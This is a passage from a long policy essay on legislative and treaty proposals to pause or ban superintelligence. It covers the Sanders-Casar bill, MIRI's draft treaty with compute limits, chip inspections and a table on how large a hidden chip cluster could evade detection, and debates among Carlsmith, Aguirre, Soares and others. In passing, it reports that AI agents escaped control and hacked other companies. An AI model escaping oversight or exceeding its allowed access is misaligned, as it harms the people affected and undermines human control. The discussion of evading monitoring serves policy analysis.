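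The pause is weaker than it first appears, because it ends when the department has rules in place, whether or not anyone has shown that AI is safe. An administration that wanted development to resume could staff the department quickly, write lenient rules and end the pause within months, while one that wanted a long pause could take its time. PauseAI's proposal ties the end of the pause to safety, which is harder to judge but also harder to satisfy through formalities alone. The permanent ban would remain in force under either administration, though the department would have to decide what the ban covered.

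In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate and they lacked safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, even though all had recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. This is a good argument, especially since Anthropic dropped its promise in February on the grounds that it could not stop alone, and a law would at least stop its American competitors too.

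Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill went much further than what the signatories of the employees' letter in July had asked for.

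### Defining superintelligence in law

The bill's first definition fits artificial general intelligence (AGI), which researchers usually define as AI roughly as capable as a person, better than it fits superintelligence. The words "match" and "a broad range" make its threshold much lower than that of MIRI's draft treaty, which is AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The bill's summary also does not specify which humans a system has to match. A model that programs, translates and solves mathematical problems better than most people might already qualify if the standard is an average adult, but might not if it is the best expert in each field.

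A law that banned only superintelligence, as MIRI defines it, would allow a system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and AI research but worse than people at some unrelated task. Such a system could be extremely dangerous, which is a good reason for the bill to cover precursors as well. The clause about systems that someone could easily modify is also sensible, because better tools alone can make a model far more capable, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo.

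But the precursor traits probably cover models already in use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on their list of traits. *Reason* concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw today's frontier models. Lawyers could argue over whether the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill doesn't qualify "automate" in that way.

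Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the department could supervise the removal of a forbidden trait instead of banning the whole model. That might work for knowledge of biological weapons. It would be much harder for AI research, because a model that is good at writing software is also good at writing the software that trains AI. Removing that ability would also remove much of what people use the model for.

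This partly supports an objection from ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, whose president called a ban "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. This argument is weak against a ban on superintelligence because he does not weigh those benefits against a ten per cent risk of extinction, but it is stronger against a precursor clause broad enough to take useful models away from hospitals and laboratories.

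*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a legislator would use precursors. Some proposals define the forbidden system as one that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer thinks such a definition is useless in practice because the law has to apply before the harm occurs, and recommends banning specific earlier steps with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do. The bill's second definition has the fault the lawyer describes, because nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, and once a system had shown that it could, prosecution would come too late.

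The precursor clause follows half of this advice. It targets earlier steps, but a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is not a clear threshold. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence, whereas inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is.

The lawyer also wants strict liability, which would hold a developer responsible for crossing the line even without intent or carelessness. Reason objects that the bill is already too harsh because its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Both fears are reasonable, since strict rules might imprison a researcher who honestly misjudged a model, and lenient ones might let a company escape by claiming it did not know what it was building. The bill's vague wording makes the first problem worse. American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give people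 fair notice of what it forbids, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison over a trait that "could lead to" something else would certainly challenge the law on that ground.

A compute threshold would be much clearer, though regulators would have to keep lowering it and it would cover some harmless systems. The new department could use a threshold to decide which projects need permission and its tests of ability to decide which projects get it. In most cases, prosecutors would then only have to show that a company had trained above the limit without approval.

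### Marcus's objection to a permanent ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the bill on 3 September, the day its sponsors announced it and before they had released the full text. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people know much more about regulating AI and giving it the intended goals. He also supports a federal AI agency, which he had recommended to the Senate in 2023. But he thinks a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI, imposed by the United States alone, is too broad and would guarantee that the country falls behind.

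He also said the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and the trouble over definitions supports this. His complaint that they focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones is less convincing, because their announcement relied heavily on the Hugging Face break-in.

The sponsors' bill would partly address the problem of the US acting alone by making it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and, in the meantime, to hold other countries back with export controls. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping of China, who was visiting Washington that week. Some people in the technology industry object to any compulsory American pause before an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any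 other industry", Roll Call reports. That is a fair reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address what happens if China refuses to stop.

A ban by the leading country could still delay superintelligence. Suppose American laboratories are one year from building it and foreign ones are two years away. If the Americans stopped and everyone else continued at the same speed, it would arrive a year later, three times the delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait after each new model. The delay might be longer, because foreign laboratories could no longer copy American advances. But a foreign laboratory would then build it first, possibly with less care, unless governments had used the year to agree on a wider ban.

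The temporary pause that Marcus might accept has the same problem, because the United States would still lose its lead if it stopped alone for several years. His objection to permanence is therefore separate from his objection to acting alone, and is about incentives. Only another act of Congress could lift the ban, so a company that solved the safety problem would gain nothing from the solution until legislators changed the law.

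Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's wording would let developers keep making narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority "with high assurance" that people could control it.

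| Proposal | What it would stop | What would let work proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Bengio's speech | Frontier systems that nobody has shown to be safe | Proof of safety to independent experts, before training and before deployment |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence, and systems with a precursor trait | Another act of Congress |
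| Sanders-Casar pause | Other advanced AI development | A working federal department with safety rules and a review process |
| Aguirre's wording | Systems that are not well below the current frontier | Demonstration "with high assurance" to an independent authority |

Aguirre's version is milder than the Sanders-Casar ban only in the long run. In 2026 no developer could give the assurance it requires, so it would immediately stop all work at the frontier, and lenient rules from a new department would not be enough to restart that work. Marcus rejects the bill for going too far, but the alternative he recommends could hold companies back for longer than the bill's temporary pause. His alternative is also very close to the strict licence Russell described to the Senate in 2023.

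Some groups that worry about superintelligence want less than a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive had earlier asked Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable agreement that each side could verify.

### The British bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law.

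Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Only about one in twenty members of the two houses signed, but few of the signatories could be dismissed as radicals. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

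A British ban would have some direct effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But its parent company could move the forbidden work to the United States, where most of the other leading laboratories already are. The bill matters more as a diplomatic step, since a government that had banned superintelligence at home would be in a better position to ask others to do the same. Sobel would also face the same problem of definition as the American bill. A British court would need a way to tell whether a system would be superintelligent before it was built, because by the time one existed the ban would have failed.

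### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. Bills under the Ten Minute Rule rarely get far without the government's support, because the government controls most of the debating time and a single MP's objection can block a bill once its time runs out. Sobel's best hope is probably that Burnham takes up the international part of the letter, which does not require Parliament to pass anything.

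The Sanders-Casar bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, has not passed either chamber. In September, Fortune considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump's talk of winning the race to superintelligence suggests that he would veto it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) argued that even if the bill failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

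Casar has since turned to a narrower measure. In early November, a day after METR published its findings about Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Reason reports that he then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. The bill would pause recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation.

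A bill limiting recursive self-improvement would have a better chance of passing than the full ban, because people who disagree about superintelligence already want such limits. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, and Newsom's administration has recommended letting California cap recursive self-improvement. The bill would also act earlier than a ban on superintelligence, by restricting the process most likely to produce it. But when asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. Legislators would still have to decide how much of the work on new models AI may do.

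## MIRI's draft treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI wants a worldwide treaty because a ban in one country would leave laboratories elsewhere free to continue. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta have drafted one in full, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft is detailed enough for others to ask whether a halt would really prevent superintelligence, as campaigners for a halt ask of every milder measure.

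The United States and China would run the agreement together as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

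The treaty text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, but the treaty hardly relies on the definition, because it treats anyone who trains a system above certain limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are building. This avoids most of the trouble over wording in the Sanders-Casar bill.

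### Limits on training

The limits refer to the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No report or permission |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, when training an existing model further | Banned |

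California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a hundred times the threshold for the treaty's ban. The ban would even have covered some models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train. People could keep using such models but could not train them much further. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. It made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

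Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the computing power used in training. They set that limit low to leave a margin for better training methods, which have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds every year.

Some of that margin has already gone. If methods kept improving at the same rate, they became more than four times as efficient between August 2025 and December 2026, so a training run at the limit would now produce roughly what 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations produced in August 2025. To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations.

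### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. The treaty measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone whose linked chips have more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared building open to inspectors. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, but groups of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely.

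Inspectors would reach every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest groups of chips would take about two years. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days for all of this, so either the deadline or the timetable would have to change.

Inspectors could trace chips through sales records, satellite images and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. They could also look for unusual electricity demand. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough power to hide a data centre's demand.

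New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the treaty, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members could not sell chips to countries outside the agreement without special permission.

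Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work a company reports. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so chips linked by slow cables can answer users' questions but are almost useless for large-scale training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

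### A medical company under the treaty

Suppose a medical software company owns 500 H100s, worth about $16 million at 2025 prices. It wants to use 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train a model that reads hospital scans. At the chip speed the paper assumes, training would take about a week.

1. The company declares its chips. By day 100 inspectors have registered them, and they accompany the chips to a monitored site.
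2. The planned run is above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, so the company's government sends the technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total computing power.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Either can refuse permission.
4. The company trains the model. The technical body can ask for copies along the way and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
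5. Afterwards the technical body may test the finished model to see whether the limits are still low enough.

If the company let the run continue, the ban would apply after 23 days. If the run started from an existing general model instead of a new one, the lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply, and the run would pass it on the third day. The technical body could exempt medical projects, but the United States or China could veto the exemption.

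A hobbyist running 16 H100s continuously at home would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The largest data centres could do it in under three hours, so inspectors would visit them first.

### Restrictions on research

If researchers kept finding better methods, people could eventually build dangerous systems with the chips the treaty allows. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips and methods for spreading training over many small sites. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

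The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the agreement. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where former researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI.

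The closest precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Whether that rule violates the right to free speech is unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on teaching certain kinds of computer science would probably face the same challenge. Offering scientists other work might be easier. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their knowledge.

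### Violators, outsiders and the end of the halt

A country that suspects another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the suspected country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families.

The council could respond to a violation with closer monitoring or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against countries inside or outside the treaty. These include seizing chips, sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. The attacking state would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making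 more.

Like Yudkowsky's 2023 moratorium, the treaty has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions. Researchers would need a track record of several years in solving problems with giving AI the intended goals, and wide agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong protection against misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not want to rely on it. Resuming would formally require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt after the other thought the problem was solved.

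### What the halt would cost

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the treaty has drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its lead in AI. Inspections might expose commercial and military secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track researchers and control computing.

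They answer the last point by comparing it with the alternative. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. This argument is strong for someone who expects such a system soon, but weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, because the surveillance would begin at once.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes this danger more seriously. He thinks that verifying with high confidence that no one is secretly working on algorithms would require surveillance much more frightening than tracking chips. He also thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian countries catch up. MIRI's treaty does not remove that trade-off, since it would let China catch up with the United States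 in return for both countries stopping.

### Secret projects and better algorithms

Whether a secret project could succeed depends on how many chips it needs. Nobody knows how many calculations it would take to build a superintelligence, but suppose it would take 10<sup>27</sup>, ten times California's threshold. The table uses the paper's assumptions about chip speed and its judgement of how easily inspectors could find each group of chips.

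| H100s in the secret project | Chance of hiding them | Time needed at first | Time needed after four years of progress at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very low | 4 months | 1.4 days |
| 10,000 | Low | 3 years | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 32 years | 5 months |
| 100 | High | 320 years | 4 years |

To cheat on the treaty, a government would have to hide 100,000 chips for four months or 10,000 for three years. Enough chips for this may already exist outside any official record because, according to the MIRI paper, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The power supply would be harder to hide than the chips.

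If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, after four years a secret project could use about a hundredth of the chips and take only slightly longer to finish. The research ban is therefore essential to a long halt. If the ban slowed progress to 20 per cent a year, four years at that rate would cut the times in the table by only about half. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have no warning of another such idea.

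Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. If the leading countries stopped and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a project with 1 per cent of their computing power could catch up in about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a halt, partly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophe for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. That is a serious problem for MIRI, which rejects short pauses mainly because it thinks decades may be necessary.

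### Models that can already do research

The treaty focuses on training because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build a superintelligence. If they could, companies might make progress by running those models on the declared chips. Scher and colleagues warned that once anyone had trained a model able to automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive checks.

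By late 2026 that point was close or already past, judging by the speed-up METR had measured at Anthropic. A slow cable would not stop a model from designing a better algorithm. Inspectors would have to examine what companies and their customers ask models to do, and distinguish ordinary programming from forbidden research. Companies already scan for requests for help with biological weapons, but those are much easier to recognise.

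Governments could get around this by switching off the most capable models, but the treaty would then lose one of its main attractions, that people could keep the AI they had. The delay therefore supports MIRI's argument for stopping early but makes its 2025 treaty less adequate.

### Whether the United States and China would agree

MIRI's researchers concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign the treaty. They believe a joint agreement is necessary because an American halt alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, the halt might gain a couple of years.

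Carlsmith gives an example in which each country would want to stop if it trusted the other to stop, contrary to the usual objection that each would cheat whatever the other did. In the example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if your rival has stopped, racing would raise the risk to your own people from 10 to 50 per cent, and winning may not be worth that.

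This only works if both governments believe something like those numbers. A leader who puts the risk at 1 per cent would race anyway, and President Trump's talk of winning the race suggests his view is closer to that. MIRI expects political will to follow once leaders understand the danger. That may be right, but it means the treaty depends on campaigners first convincing leaders that the risk is high.

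In the meantime, Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries move gradually, starting with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. They would then tell each other about large data centres and training runs, and test ways of checking how chips are used. They would accept limits only later. Arms control has often developed this way, though slowly.

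### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

Arms control shows that rivals will accept intrusive inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras. States have declared 97 chemical weapons factories, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed.

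Treaties have a much worse record of preventing every violation. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. The treaty is generally considered a success because fewer states have nuclear weapons than might have otherwise. A superintelligence treaty with the same record would have failed four times, and MIRI thinks one failure could kill everyone. The 1987 missile treaty was also meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019.

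This helps explain why MIRI's draft is so explicit about force. Its precedents include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither target had nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that a past promise not to retaliate would restrain China if the United States bombed one of its data centres, or the United States if China did the same. Scher and colleagues reply that an open threat makes violations less likely and that clear rules make the threat harder to abuse. The threat works best against smaller countries, while between the two main powers the treaty would depend mostly on both wanting it to last.

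The draft also has a flaw in its voting rules. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. But a member may carry out a strike without the council's approval, and the council reviews it only afterwards. A government could therefore find it easier to bomb a suspicious building than to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based its inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Negotiators could copy that rule, though neither the United States nor China would like it.

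### PauseAI and Aguirre

PauseAI's treaty would require both safety and democratic control before training of the most powerful systems could resume. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China decide when to resume. This better reflects who has the power to stop AI, but it is much less democratic, since most of the world would have no vote.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would limit a narrower class of systems. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which Carlsmith discusses, he proposes giving up AI that is at once highly capable, general and able to act on its own. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of these qualities, such as a system that excels at predicting how proteins fold but can do little else, or one that answers questions on many subjects but can't act on its own.

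Aguirre's proposal would preserve more of AI's benefits than MIRI's limit on all large training runs, and governments might accept it more easily. He would also use chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips and limit how fast they run. But people can often turn an AI tool into an agent by adding software that lets it take actions, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use systems after training. Carlsmith likes the general idea but expects people to lose more of what they want from AI than Aguirre hopes.

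At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for slower AI development and more coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith takes a position between MIRI and the supporters of milder rules. He thinks governments should acquire the ability to restrain AI before they know whether they will need it, which he calls "building the brakes". He writes that if nobody can slow development, "our plan is to die" in any situation where survival requires slowing down. Someone who thinks the risk is fairly low can accept this argument, because it does not require stopping now.

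Carlsmith would make it illegal under domestic law for a company to proceed until an independent body certified that it met clear safety standards, with evidence at least as detailed as for a nuclear reactor. Internationally, he puts most of his hope in controlling chips. He wants any halt to include a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough, followed by another check at the next level of ability. This process would resemble a responsible scaling policy, except that companies could not rewrite it.

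Carlsmith also objects to the very high standards that some campaigners set for ending a halt. Delay does harm, because people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity still faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He assumes that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

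If the risk starts at 10 per cent and a year of safety research cuts it to 8, waiting is clearly worthwhile. If after some years the risk is 1 per cent and another year would cut it only to 0.95, Carlsmith's reasoning favours going ahead, even though many scientists might still disagree about safety. This conflicts with the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a broad consensus. The reasoning also depends on measuring the remaining risk, which nobody can do at present.

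Approval would be especially hard between rival countries. An inspector who judges whether a new American system is safe needs to see how it works, and a Chinese inspector might share that knowledge with China. Under MIRI's treaty, this would be less of a problem during the halt, because companies could use only approved methods, which are mostly well known. The problem would return when the halt ended, and Carlsmith has no full solution.

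MIRI's researchers agree with much of this. They want governments to start immediately on tracking chips, setting up hotlines and developing ways to monitor chip use. But they reject waiting to see whether a halt is necessary, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous and a halt has to come before that. The best compromise is probably to build the capacity to halt now and agree in advance on a cautious trigger for using it, as Barnett and Thiergart proposed for companies.

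Carlsmith also disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety research to campaign for restraint. He expects a halt to last only a few years, so its value would depend on what researchers achieve in that time.

### Whether a treaty could come in time

In September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares used the anniversary of their book to demand urgent action. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described the escapes by OpenAI's agents that year. Soares (2026) had argued a day earlier, in the essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, that people must heed such warning signs at once.

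Others who share their urgency no longer look mainly to diplomacy. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down, and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He advises campaigners to concentrate on the AI companies and the state of California, and would turn to the federal government after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. An international treaty is not among his main recommendations.

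If that timetable is right, MIRI's gradual path to a treaty is too slow. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, so an early agreement would need inspectors at every large site. But governments could carry out the most important part quickly. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are, and Scher and colleagues think the agencies could locate the other large ones within days or weeks. An emergency agreement between the United States and China to inspect those sites and stop the biggest training runs would leave out small groups of chips and most research. It might hold for a year or two, long enough to negotiate the rest of the treaty.

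## Whether asking for more achieves more or less

MIRI's treaty depends on persuading political leaders that the danger is real. Some campaigners think that experts who share their fears have made this harder by keeping quiet. They argue that when an expert privately wants a halt but publicly asks only for a small step, legislators conclude that the danger is small too. The usual reply is that legislators would ignore anyone who asked for a halt. Both sides are predicting how people will react, so evidence could in principle decide between them, but there isn't much evidence yet, and little of it concerns AI laws directly.

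### The argument from candour

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. When they discussed a halt with investors, politicians and AI safety researchers, they kept meeting people who thought that stopping would be best but was not feasible, and that asking for it would make politicians take their other proposals less seriously. These people therefore kept quiet about it while avoiding outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

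Leahy and Alfour say that experts' silence damaged their own campaign. Politicians told them that they were in the minority, and that most people working on AI safety thought there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models. Amodei could present a moratorium as extreme and responsible scaling policies as the sensible alternative. Each expert who stays silent also makes it harder for the next to speak up, so a view that many hold in private can look fringe. Leahy and Alfour wanted leading organisations to announce together that a sane world would stop AI development, and that otherwise there was a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would die.

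Several readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't conceal that they would prefer $20. Another suspected that many of the silent experts did not think development should stop, and worried that campaigners would start treating genuine disagreement as dishonesty. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour rejected the claim that lies of omission are not lies.

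| What the expert thinks is best | What the expert tells legislators | Whether this misleads them |
|---|---|---|
| A halt | Licensing would deal with the danger | Yes |
| A halt | A halt would be best, but licensing is more likely to pass | No |
| Licensing | Licensing would deal with the danger | No, though the expert may be wrong |

The charge of dishonesty is fair only when an expert conceals a preference for a halt. But legislators can't tell that expert from one who sincerely prefers licensing, because both say the same thing. Experts therefore have good reason to say which policy they most want, even when nobody asks.

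Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". But Christiano's essay on responsible scaling policies came out the same day, and he and Holden Karnofsky said openly that they preferred a worldwide pause in principle. They recommended something smaller and explained why, which is honest even if the recommendation was a mistake.

Company heads are a better target. A commenter on the essay recalled that a senator asked Sam Altman in May 2023 about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. When Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". The commenter added that Amodei, who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent on a podcast that year, gave no such figure in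 his own Senate testimony.

The charge that scientists demand too little has become much weaker against Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who have publicly asked for a prohibition on superintelligence since October 2025. However, Bengio's speech to the Security Council left it unclear whether he would choose a halt or strict licensing.

### Soares on speaking frankly

Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest even if they lost influence as a result. Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that honesty gains influence. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they dared to say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that recursive self-improvement and a superintelligence wiping everyone out were bigger worries, and that it could start in as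 little as three years.

Soares had also advised the people drafting California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. After the veto, one of the drafters concluded that this advice was wrong, because an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded the opposite. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance objected that AI regulation would help China or protect established companies, which suggested to him that they saw it as ordinary business regulation. He thought a bill that required yearly reports might make people suspicious, because anyone who expected everyone to die would ask for more.

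This undersells SB 1047, which would also have stopped companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. A few months after his essay, California passed the weaker SB 53, so his friend was right that a milder bill could become law. Soares has a stronger case on whether that bill was worth passing.

His main evidence that frankness works is the praise his book with Yudkowsky received before publication. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly. People can also call a book an important warning without wanting the treaty it proposes. The friend who worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but noted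 that frankness might have failed in 2023 even if it works in 2025.

### The case for asking for less

An adviser known for demanding a halt may lose access to the officials who write the rules. A large demand can also split a coalition, as when the Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the Sanders-Casar ban.

Campaigners may also look foolish if no disaster comes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent thinks it probably won't happen, and if it didn't, most people would remember the call for a halt as a false alarm. If governments did halt development, nobody could prove that the halt had prevented anything. The demand could still be right, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. But the risk of looking foolish is a good reason to state the odds plainly and not to predict certain doom by a particular date, especially for campaigners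 who expect to need the public's trust for years.

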